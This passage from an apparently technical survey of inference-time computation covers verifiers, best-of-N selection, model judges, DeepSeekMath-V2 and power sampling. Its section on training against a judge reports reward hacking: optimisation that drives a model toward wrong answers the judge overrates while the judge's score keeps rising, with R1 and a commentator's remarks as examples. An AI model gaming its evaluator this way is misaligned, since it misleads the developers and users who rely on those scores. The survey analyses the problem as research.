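(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. In the example, a = 0.05 and s = 0.145, so the chance of success is 5% with one sample, 27% with ten, and about 34% with 100 or more.

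A checker can also reject correct answers, which matters most when there are few samples. Iyengar reports that a software agent solved 32.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt at each. Filtering those attempts through a model-based checker lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some working solutions and there were no other attempts to replace them.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses this ceiling to argue that a weak model cannot always catch up with a strong one by sampling more. If the strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the weak model's accuracy among accepted answers, no number of samples will close the gap. A model that solved the example problem 40% of the time would stay ahead of the 5% model, whose ceiling is 34%.

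They tested the argument on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and much more extensive tests to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt from GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where accepting a wrong program does harm. When that harm is four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation is free. Programs for easy tasks pass early, so extra attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The 34% checker in the example is worth using only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the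 benefit of a right one.

These results do not contradict the large gains that Brown and colleagues found, because Brown and colleagues used the same tests to select programs and to grade them. Stroebl and colleagues point out that this set-up would have hidden the problem they found. Their evidence comes only from short coding tasks, and much of the effect comes from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The ceiling disappears with a proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof.

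Iyengar found a seemingly opposite pattern on HumanEval, where 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that most of its accepted programs are still right.

### Best-of-N with a flawed scorer

Many selectors score each answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. Best-of-N draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Accuracy can then fall as N grows, which cannot happen with the checker in the example.

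Suppose 5% of the model's samples are right, and a scorer ranks them above all the wrong ones except for 1 sample in 1,000, which is wrong but scores higher than any right answer. Best-of-N succeeds only if the N samples include a right answer and none of these overrated ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.949^N.

| Samples | Right answer present | Right answer returned with the 10% checker | Right answer returned by best-of-N |
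| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 34% | 90% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | under 0.1% |

The scorer is very good on average, yet with enough samples it almost always picks a wrong answer.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general theory. Let ε be the scorer's typical error (the root mean square) on answers drawn from the model. Let C measure how far an ideal answerer favours answers that the model seldom gives. For an ideal answerer that always solves the example problem, C is 1/0.05 = 20. With true rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

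C/N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks as N grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples. The second grows because larger samples include rarer answers, and the scorer can be badly wrong about those without much effect on its average error. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the shortfall does grow in proportion to ε√N.

They also prove that choosing N well is not always enough. No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order ε√C, but on some problems best-of-N has a shortfall of at least order ε^(2/3), whatever N is. With ε = 0.01 and C close to 1, these are roughly 0.01 and 0.05. Best-of-N nearly reaches the ε√C rate if the ideal answerer is not too much more likely than the model to give any particular answer. The example meets this condition, but the user would still have to know when to stop sampling.

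Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can do for a rare answer. It aims to return each answer y with probability

π(y) × max(0, score(y) − λ) / β,

where π(y) is the model's own probability of giving that answer. The user sets β, which controls how cautious the method is, and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates λ from one set of N samples. It then draws new samples in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.

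In the example, let right answers score 0.9, the overrated answers 1, and everything else 0. With β = 0.01, the cutoff is about 0.71. The method then returns a right answer 97% of the time and an overrated one 3% of the time. Once N is large enough to estimate the cutoff well, more samples barely change these rates.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the shortfall is at most of order ε√C, which matches the best possible guarantee for any method. For a fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N grows. Their experiments agree with this. On GSM8K with one reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell, while the accuracy of the new method did not decline.

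β is hard to choose because its ideal value depends on C and ε, which a user may not know. With β = 0.1 the method would solve the example problem only 48% of the time, and with β below 0.0001 it would always return an overrated answer. The method also cannot raise the 34% ceiling for the 10% checker, because that checker gives the same score to right answers and to the wrong ones it accepts.

### What sampling leaves undone

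Repeated sampling searches for an answer by generating candidates, and a verifier can select a right answer only if it is among them. Majority voting can replace the verifier when the model's most common answer is right, but neither sampling nor voting provides a way to tell whether that answer is right.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that good coverage alone does not make selection possible. Suppose a model gives ten answers equally often, and all but one are acceptable. Nearly every sample is good, but the samples would look the same whichever answer was the bad one, so no amount of sampling can identify it. Identifying it requires information from another source, such as a test, a proof checker or a reviewer who knows something about the task.

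In one experiment, they tested the value of such information directly by keeping a fixed set of Qwen3.6-27B's attempts at SWE-bench tasks and changing only what the model comparing them could see. Giving that model access to the code repository raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%, and the share of the possible improvement that selection captured from 24% to 40%.

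## Using a model to check answers

When a task has no answer key or test suite, developers can have a model score each candidate answer. Using more inference-time computation for checking, for example by having the model examine the same answer many times, can make the scores more reliable. But the model must already have learned what a good answer looks like, usually from examples that people labelled.

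### Five kinds of checker

| Checker | What it reads | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome reward model | The problem and a complete answer | One number |
| Process reward model | The problem and a solution divided into steps | A number for each step |
| Judge that writes a critique | The problem and one or more answers | A critique, then a score or a preference |
| Rubric-based reward | The problem, an answer and a list of criteria | A score for each criterion or one overall score |
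| Self-check | The problem and the model's own answer | A critique or score, and often a revised answer |

An outcome reward model trained on right-or-wrong labels predicts the probability that an answer is right. If the labels are preferences between pairs of answers, the model usually learns a score r such that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). If A scores one point higher than B, there is a 73% chance that people prefer A.

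The labels for a process reward model come either from people or from the outcomes of rollouts that continue from each step, as *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes. If six of eight continuations from a step reach the right answer, the step might get a label of 0.75. Rollout labels don't require anyone to read the steps, but the final answers still have to be checked. A false step can also get a high label, because a capable model may notice the error and recover from it. The step scores then have to be combined into a single score for the solution. If each of ten steps has a score of 0.95, the product is 0.60 but the minimum is 0.95, so the choice of rule determines how heavily long solutions are penalised.

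A judge that writes a critique uses extra computation before it gives a score. With a rubric, people typically decide in advance what counts as good, and the model only applies their criteria. These types overlap, since a single system can critique its own work against a rubric.

### When checking is easier than solving

A program checks a path through a maze by confirming that no move crosses a wall and that the last move reaches the exit. A path of 200 moves takes about 200 such checks, but finding the path may take a long search through dead ends. Similarly, confirming a step in a formal proof is much easier than finding it.

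How much easier it is to check an answer than to find one depends on the exact question. It is easy to check that a path leads out of a maze, but checking that it is the shortest path may require searching much of the rest of the maze.

Maze solutions and formal proofs are easy to check because the problem defines a complete test of success. Essays and legal briefs have no such test. A forecast can't be checked until the event happens or fails to happen, and even then a single outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability. The quality of a research plan depends partly on what its experiments will find, which nobody knows before running them. A checker for any of these may need to know as much as the author, or more.

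### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea that checking is easier into something researchers can measure. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers from a model f. A checker g scores the answers, and a weight w, which depends on the score, makes some answers more likely and others less likely. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

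gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f).

In most of their experiments, the weight was 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The gap is then the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the earlier example, where the model is right 5% of the time and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the gap is 34% − 5%, or 29 percentage points.

A checker can be right more often than the generator without making the accepted answers more accurate. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time and a checker accepts 10% of answers at random. The checker's verdict is correct 82% of the time, mostly because it rejects wrong answers. Yet only 10% of the accepted answers are right, the same as without the checker, so the gap is zero.

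A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and averages the results.

In tests, base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families each wrote 128 answers per question and then checked their own answers. One method took the model's probability for the word "Correct" as the score. Another had the model reason in writing before giving a score, and a third compared answers in a knockout tournament.

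In mathematics, larger models usually had a modest positive gap. For Qwen-2 72B, each of three checks gained 2.1 to 2.5 points on its own, and requiring answers to pass all three gained 3.65 points. The smallest models mostly gained nothing. When models checked answers by writing out their reasoning and giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

On factual questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of them correctly, and filtering changed this by less than 0.3 percentage points. Song and colleagues had predicted this, because a model that does not know a fact has little to check an answer against.

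On small 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering, which is surprising because large sudoku puzzles are in theory much harder to solve than to check. Filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of checking mathematics but not of checking sudoku. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, but the results do show that a task can be easy to check in principle and still too hard for a particular model to check.

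These models are now old and their answers were limited to 512 tokens, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models. Song and colleagues also reported results at the thresholds that worked best, so the measurements relied partly on answer keys.

When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the strength of the checker and shrank with the strength of the generator, because stronger generators made mistakes that were harder to spot. This is a problem for developers of the most capable models, who have no stronger model to use as a checker. Training a model repeatedly on answers it had approved itself did not solve the problem, as the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Pass@k also fell for large k, possibly because the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

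### Models that correct themselves

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models of the time to review and revise their answers. Without outside feedback, revising generally did not improve accuracy and often lowered it. Some earlier studies that reported success had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, which kept correct answers from being changed.

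Revision can easily lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right, because there are more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Suppose 90 out of 100 answers are right and revision spoils 5% of those, or 4.5 answers. Revision then has to fix 45% of the wrong answers to keep accuracy at 90%.

Models also tend to overrate their own work. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their answers out of 10, the most common score was 10. A year later, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

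Since 2023, developers have begun to train models to check their work instead of only prompting them. R1-Zero rechecked its steps more often as it was trained with rewards based on an answer key. DeepSeekMath-V2's training went further by rewarding the model for assessing its own work accurately. The 2023 finding is best read as a result about models without such training. The training itself brought in outside information about which answers were right.

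### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so neither an answer key nor a formal proof checker can grade them. DeepSeek started with 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them against a rubric. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw scored 0.

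DeepSeek used these scores to train a verifier by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The verifier takes a problem, a proof and the rubric as input, but no reference proof. It then describes any flaws in the proof and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, as long as its output follows the required format.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full marks even if the flaws it describes do not exist. DeepSeek therefore had experts score the critiques as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The meta-verifier rates whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score, and DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average quality of the critiques, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate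 as before. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the reward, some of the rise may reflect critiques that scored higher without being better.

The next step was to train the proof generator, which started from the verifier's weights. It writes a proof, then a critique and a score of that proof. If the format is correct, its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-critique).

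If the self-critique gets full marks for quality, a correct proof that the generator rates as correct receives a reward of 1. A proof with a fatal flaw receives 0.24 if the generator scores it 0, but nothing if the generator scores it 1. A proof with minor errors receives 0.62 with an accurate self-score and at most 0.50 with a self-score of 1. The reward is therefore higher for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and highest for fixing it.

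As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for people and the verifier to find. DeepSeek responded by using more computation to label new proofs:

1. The verifier writes n independent critiques of each proof.
2. For every critique that reports a flaw, the system runs m meta-verifications and accepts the critique if a majority confirm it.
3. If at least k of the critiques that give the lowest score pass this test, that score becomes the proof's label. If no critique reports a flaw that survives the test, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

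Suppose a single critique has a 10% chance of catching a subtle flaw. With 64 independent critiques, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.9^64, or 99.9%. If the verifier cannot recognise the flaw at all, more critiques don't help. Generating many critiques in this way replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek reports that the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement.

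The same idea works at inference time. For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It selects the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight critiques, and writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. It repeats this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. Mathematical experts graded these proofs. On problems the system did not fully solve, it typically identified real flaws in its own attempts.

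Shao and colleagues also report that DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, and that repeated self-revision improved its proofs. Both results are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the model had been trained to score well with that verifier.

DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that extra checking can make limited human judgement go much further. People still wrote the contest problems and the rubrics, scored the first proofs and critiques, and graded the final results. The starting model had also received supervised training on mathematical and programming solutions.

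AI systems now attempt research mathematics, and people still do much of the grading. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, brought together thirty experts to assess solutions from five systems. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. But a third of its responses received negative average scores for exposition, and reviewers judged the citations adequate in only seven. A verifier that scores only rigour would miss both weaknesses.

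### Judging research proposals

Experts who read the same proof can usually agree eventually on whether a step is wrong, but they agree much less about which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, other researchers agreed with a researcher's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal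 could appear, which left 92 pairs.

They estimate that other experts agree with these labels 77% of the time. This estimate combines scores from researchers who may each have rated only one of the two proposals. A more typical measure uses only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83%, but covers just 50 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. Every other model's score was within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking is unreliable. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

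Fable 5 improved with more computation, rising from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. None of the other four models in this experiment improved in both settings.

Some of the errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 did better on the other 74 pairs, with 69% accuracy. A bias like this can push accuracy below 50%, which would happen with random guessing only by chance.

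The labels are also limited because they record which proposal experts preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but its labels also come from human reviewers.

Outcomes can supply labels that do not depend on anyone's preferences. *The Tasteful Agent* takes points in long tasks where an agent had to choose between two directions, and labels the better one by what happened later. Advice from a model trained on these judgements raised another model's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. The tasks differ too much from TASTE for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that models can learn better judgement where outcomes eventually show which choices were right.

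### Training against a judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can become a bad guide once a model trains to please it. Take the scorer from the best-of-N example, which gives right answers 0.9, gives 1 to a rare kind of wrong answer, and gives everything else 0. Right answers start at 5% and the overrated ones at 0.1%. The formula from Korbak and colleagues gives the ideal result of training for each strength of the drift penalty, β:

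| Drift penalty β | Right answers | Overrated wrong answers | Judge's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 25% | 75% | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 1.00 |

As the penalty weakens, accuracy first rises sharply and then collapses, but the judge's average score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the collapse.

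DeepSeek saw this pattern while developing R1. The helpfulness reward kept rising while results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. Users may notice similar behaviour in finished models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression and does not establish how OpenAI trained the model.

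The biases in TASTE suggest how a judge of research proposals might go wrong. If the judge overvalues proposals that closely answer the question, training would probably produce proposals that echo the question, whether or not the research is worth doing. Averaging more verdicts from the same judge would reduce random errors but not this bias.

DeepSeekMath-V2 makes its verifier harder to exploit by retraining it as the generator improves. But its automatic labelling gives a proof full marks when no critique finds a flaw that the meta-verifier confirms. If the generator starts making a kind of mistake that all these checks miss, the system will label the flawed proofs as correct, train the next verifier on those labels, and reward the generator for repeating the mistake. A person who reads some of the proofs could catch the mistake, as could a formal proof checker if someone first translated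 the proofs into its language.

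## Sampling from a pretrained model's own probabilities, and what reinforcement learning adds

Every language model can score answers without labels, a judge or further training, because it assigns a probability to any text. If the answers to which a base model assigns high probability also tend to be right, developers could use those probabilities in place of a verifier.

According to the sharpening hypothesis, a popular account of reinforcement learning, training with verifiable rewards adds few new abilities and mainly concentrates probability on reasoning that the base model can already produce. If so, a better way of sampling from the base model might match the trained model. But the base model would also have to give correct reasoning a higher probability than incorrect reasoning, which the hypothesis does not claim. Otherwise, the model's probabilities would not help select which answers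 to keep.

### What base models can already solve

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In another experiment, training raised the success rate with one attempt on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

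Both can happen at once. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61%, because the trained model usually fails to solve B even in 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses could exaggerate the base models' coverage. A set of 1,024 random guesses among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind rare successes. Among the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound chain of thought. On AIME, 5 of 6 did, excluding one ambiguous case. Results showed the same pattern in programming, where guesses almost never pass a full set of tests.

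Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested, presumably because R1's solutions contained something new to it.

A language model normally assigns every possible text some probability, however small, so "beyond the base model" is hard to define exactly. In practice it has to mean "beyond what the base model finds in a certain number of attempts". A solution that appears once in a billion samples is out of reach for any user, and training that made it common would add a useful ability.

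### Replies and later evidence

The best-known reply was ProRL, which applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, summarise ProRL as showing that a model trained this long can beat the starting model even when both get many attempts. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not strictly a base model.

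In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of ProRL's developers, checked this separately for each question. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, depending on the benchmark. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses among rarely solved questions, but not more than three losses for every gain.

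The totals combine tasks with very different results. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting and trained models both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model rose from 4% to 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Most of the 48 new successes were outside mathematics, where the starting model may have had less relevant training.

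Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same dataset in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with imitation. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the imitation model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).

Smaller experiments help explain what changes during training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Most of the improvement came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned by imitation to solve artificial problems by working forwards, backwards, or either way. Reinforcement learning then taught the models that knew both methods to choose the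 right one and to apply the methods to longer problems. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50–60% on the longer problems and did not invent the other one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The evidence so far supports a limited version of the sharpening hypothesis, in which ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions its base model could already reach, with exceptions on some tasks.

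### How a model can improve without new information

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of sharpening. The theory addresses how a model can improve by learning only from its own output, which gives it no new information. The proposed explanation is that some of what a model has learned is hard to extract by ordinary sampling. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible answers is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient method for it is known or expected.

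The simplest method in this theory is best-of-N, which samples N answers and selects the one the model considers most probable, followed by training on the selected answers. Training moves the computation for this search out of inference time. This works only if the base model already gives the best answers enough probability, a condition called coverage. In this theory, the "best" answer is the most probable one, which may not be correct. If that answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the model needs 1,000 samples on average to produce it once.

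The condition is very hard to meet for long answers. A 500-token answer with a typical probability of 0.95 per token has an overall probability of about 7 in a trillion. Practical methods therefore look for an answer that is more likely than most, rather than the most likely one. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the need for coverage by deliberately exploring unusual answers, but this still only helps it find answers that the base model rates highly.

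Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This was often more accurate than greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a way to sharpen a base model without any training. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a whole answer x, including its chain of thought, the power distribution is

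p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α,

where the sum runs over every possible answer x′ and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, which they used, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

A more familiar way to sharpen a model is to lower its temperature. Sampling at temperature 1/α raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α and renormalises at each step. This gives different results from raising the probabilities of whole sequences to the power α, because it doesn't account for the tokens that could follow each choice.

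Suppose a model writes answers of two letters, with probabilities of 0.44 for ab, 0.28 for ba and 0.28 for bb, and let α be 2. Under the power distribution, starting with a has a weight of 0.44² = 0.194, while starting with b has a weight of 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157. So a is the more likely start. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities before squaring them, so a still gets 0.44² = 0.194 but b gets (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314. After renormalising, the three answers have these probabilities:

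| Answer | Base model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ab | 44% | 55% | 38% |
| ba | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| bb | 28% | 22% | 31% |

Low temperature makes the most likely answer less likely than before. Something similar can happen in reasoning when one opening has many mediocre continuations and another has a single good one. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations, which acts as a kind of planning.

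Sharpening helps only if the likely answers are right. In this example, the power distribution raises accuracy from 44% to 55% if ab is correct, but lowers it from 28% to 22% if ba is correct. Tomihari and Sato prove more generally that as α increases, accuracy on a question changes at a rate equal to the covariance between an answer's correctness and the logarithm of its probability. As a control, they applied power sampling to a model with random weights. Its answers became more probable, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

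They also relate the power distribution to reinforcement learning. Training with a drift penalty of strength β ideally multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. If the reward is the logarithm of that starting probability, the result is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Choosing α = 4 is therefore equivalent to training with β = 1/3 and rewarding likelihood instead of correctness. RLVR could raise the probability of ba if the answer key marked it correct. Power sampling has no answer key, so it relies on what the model learned in pretraining about which texts are likely.

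### Proposing and accepting changes

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. Their method builds the answer in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. The model extends the current text by one block, sampling at a low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the current block.
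3. The algorithm compares the old text x with the new text x′ and accepts the new one with probability min(1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α × q(x|x′)/q(x′|x)). Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds the next block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

In step 3, q(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. Including it stops a text from gaining an advantage only because the model proposes it often. If the proposals came from the base model at its normal temperature, the formula would simplify to the ratio of the two probabilities raised to the power α − 1. With α = 4, the algorithm would always accept a rewrite that was more likely than the old text, and would accept one half as likely 12.5% of the time. Occasionally accepting less likely text lets the algorithm move away from poor early choices.

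With enough rounds, the algorithm is certain to converge to the power distribution. But the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text, and ten may be far too few.

The rewriting also takes a lot of computation. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates N × T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rounds per block, T the length of the answer and B the block size. For their average answer of 679 tokens, this is 10 × 679/(4 × 192), or 8.84 times as many. The multiplier grows with the length of the answer, so with the same settings it would be about 114 for answers of 8,793 tokens, the average length for DeepSeek-R1 on contest problems.

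### The original results

Karan and Du compared their method with GRPO training on MATH problems. The table shows percentages of correct answers, except for AlpacaEval 2.0, where it shows an adjusted rate at which a model judge preferred the answers to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
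| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |

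Power sampling came within 4 points of reinforcement learning on mathematics. It did better than the reinforcement-learned models on programming, though those had been trained only on mathematics. Unlike GRPO, it also kept the base model's coverage over many attempts.

Much of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained.

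Power sampling's largest advantage over reinforcement learning is weak evidence for the method, because GRPO had made the model worse at programming. On HumanEval, a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, scored 21.3% before GRPO, 13.4% after it, and 73.2% with power sampling. The AlpacaEval results only weakly support using power sampling on open-ended tasks, because the differences are small and low-temperature sampling did slightly better with Phi-3.5.

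The method runs without a verifier, but Karan and Du chose α = 4 after comparing accuracy on reasoning tasks, which requires answer keys. This dependence is minor, since accuracy on MATH500 changed little once α reached 2.

### Faster versions

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026). They prove that the power distribution's weight for a next token equals its low-temperature weight times a factor for what could follow. That factor is the sum, over all possible continuations, of each continuation's probability raised to the power α.

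In the two-letter example, only *b* can follow *a*, so the factor for *a* is 1. After *b*, the two endings are equally likely, so the factor for *b* is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Multiplying the low-temperature weight of 0.314 by 0.5 gives 0.157, the weight from the power distribution.

For real text, the algorithm estimates this factor by having the model write several short continuations. At each step, it tries eight continuations of each of the eight most likely candidates and corrects for the bias from using so few. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 for the slower method, and reached about the same accuracy, 75.8%. It also raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 57.7% to 74.8%. It added only one point to a model that had already had reinforcement learning, as expected if that training had done much of the sharpening.

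Ji and colleagues also tested majority voting, which scored 78.9% on MATH500 with 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, higher than both power sampling and GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B it scored 67.0%, a few points below power sampling. Voting counts all the sampled chains of thought that reach the same answer, whereas the power distribution gives more weight to individual texts that the model already finds likely.

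Tomihari and Sato moved the extra computation from inference to training. They generated answers to 500 problems by power sampling and trained the model to imitate them. Using ordinary generation at low temperature, the resulting model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 71.4% for power sampling from the original model.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

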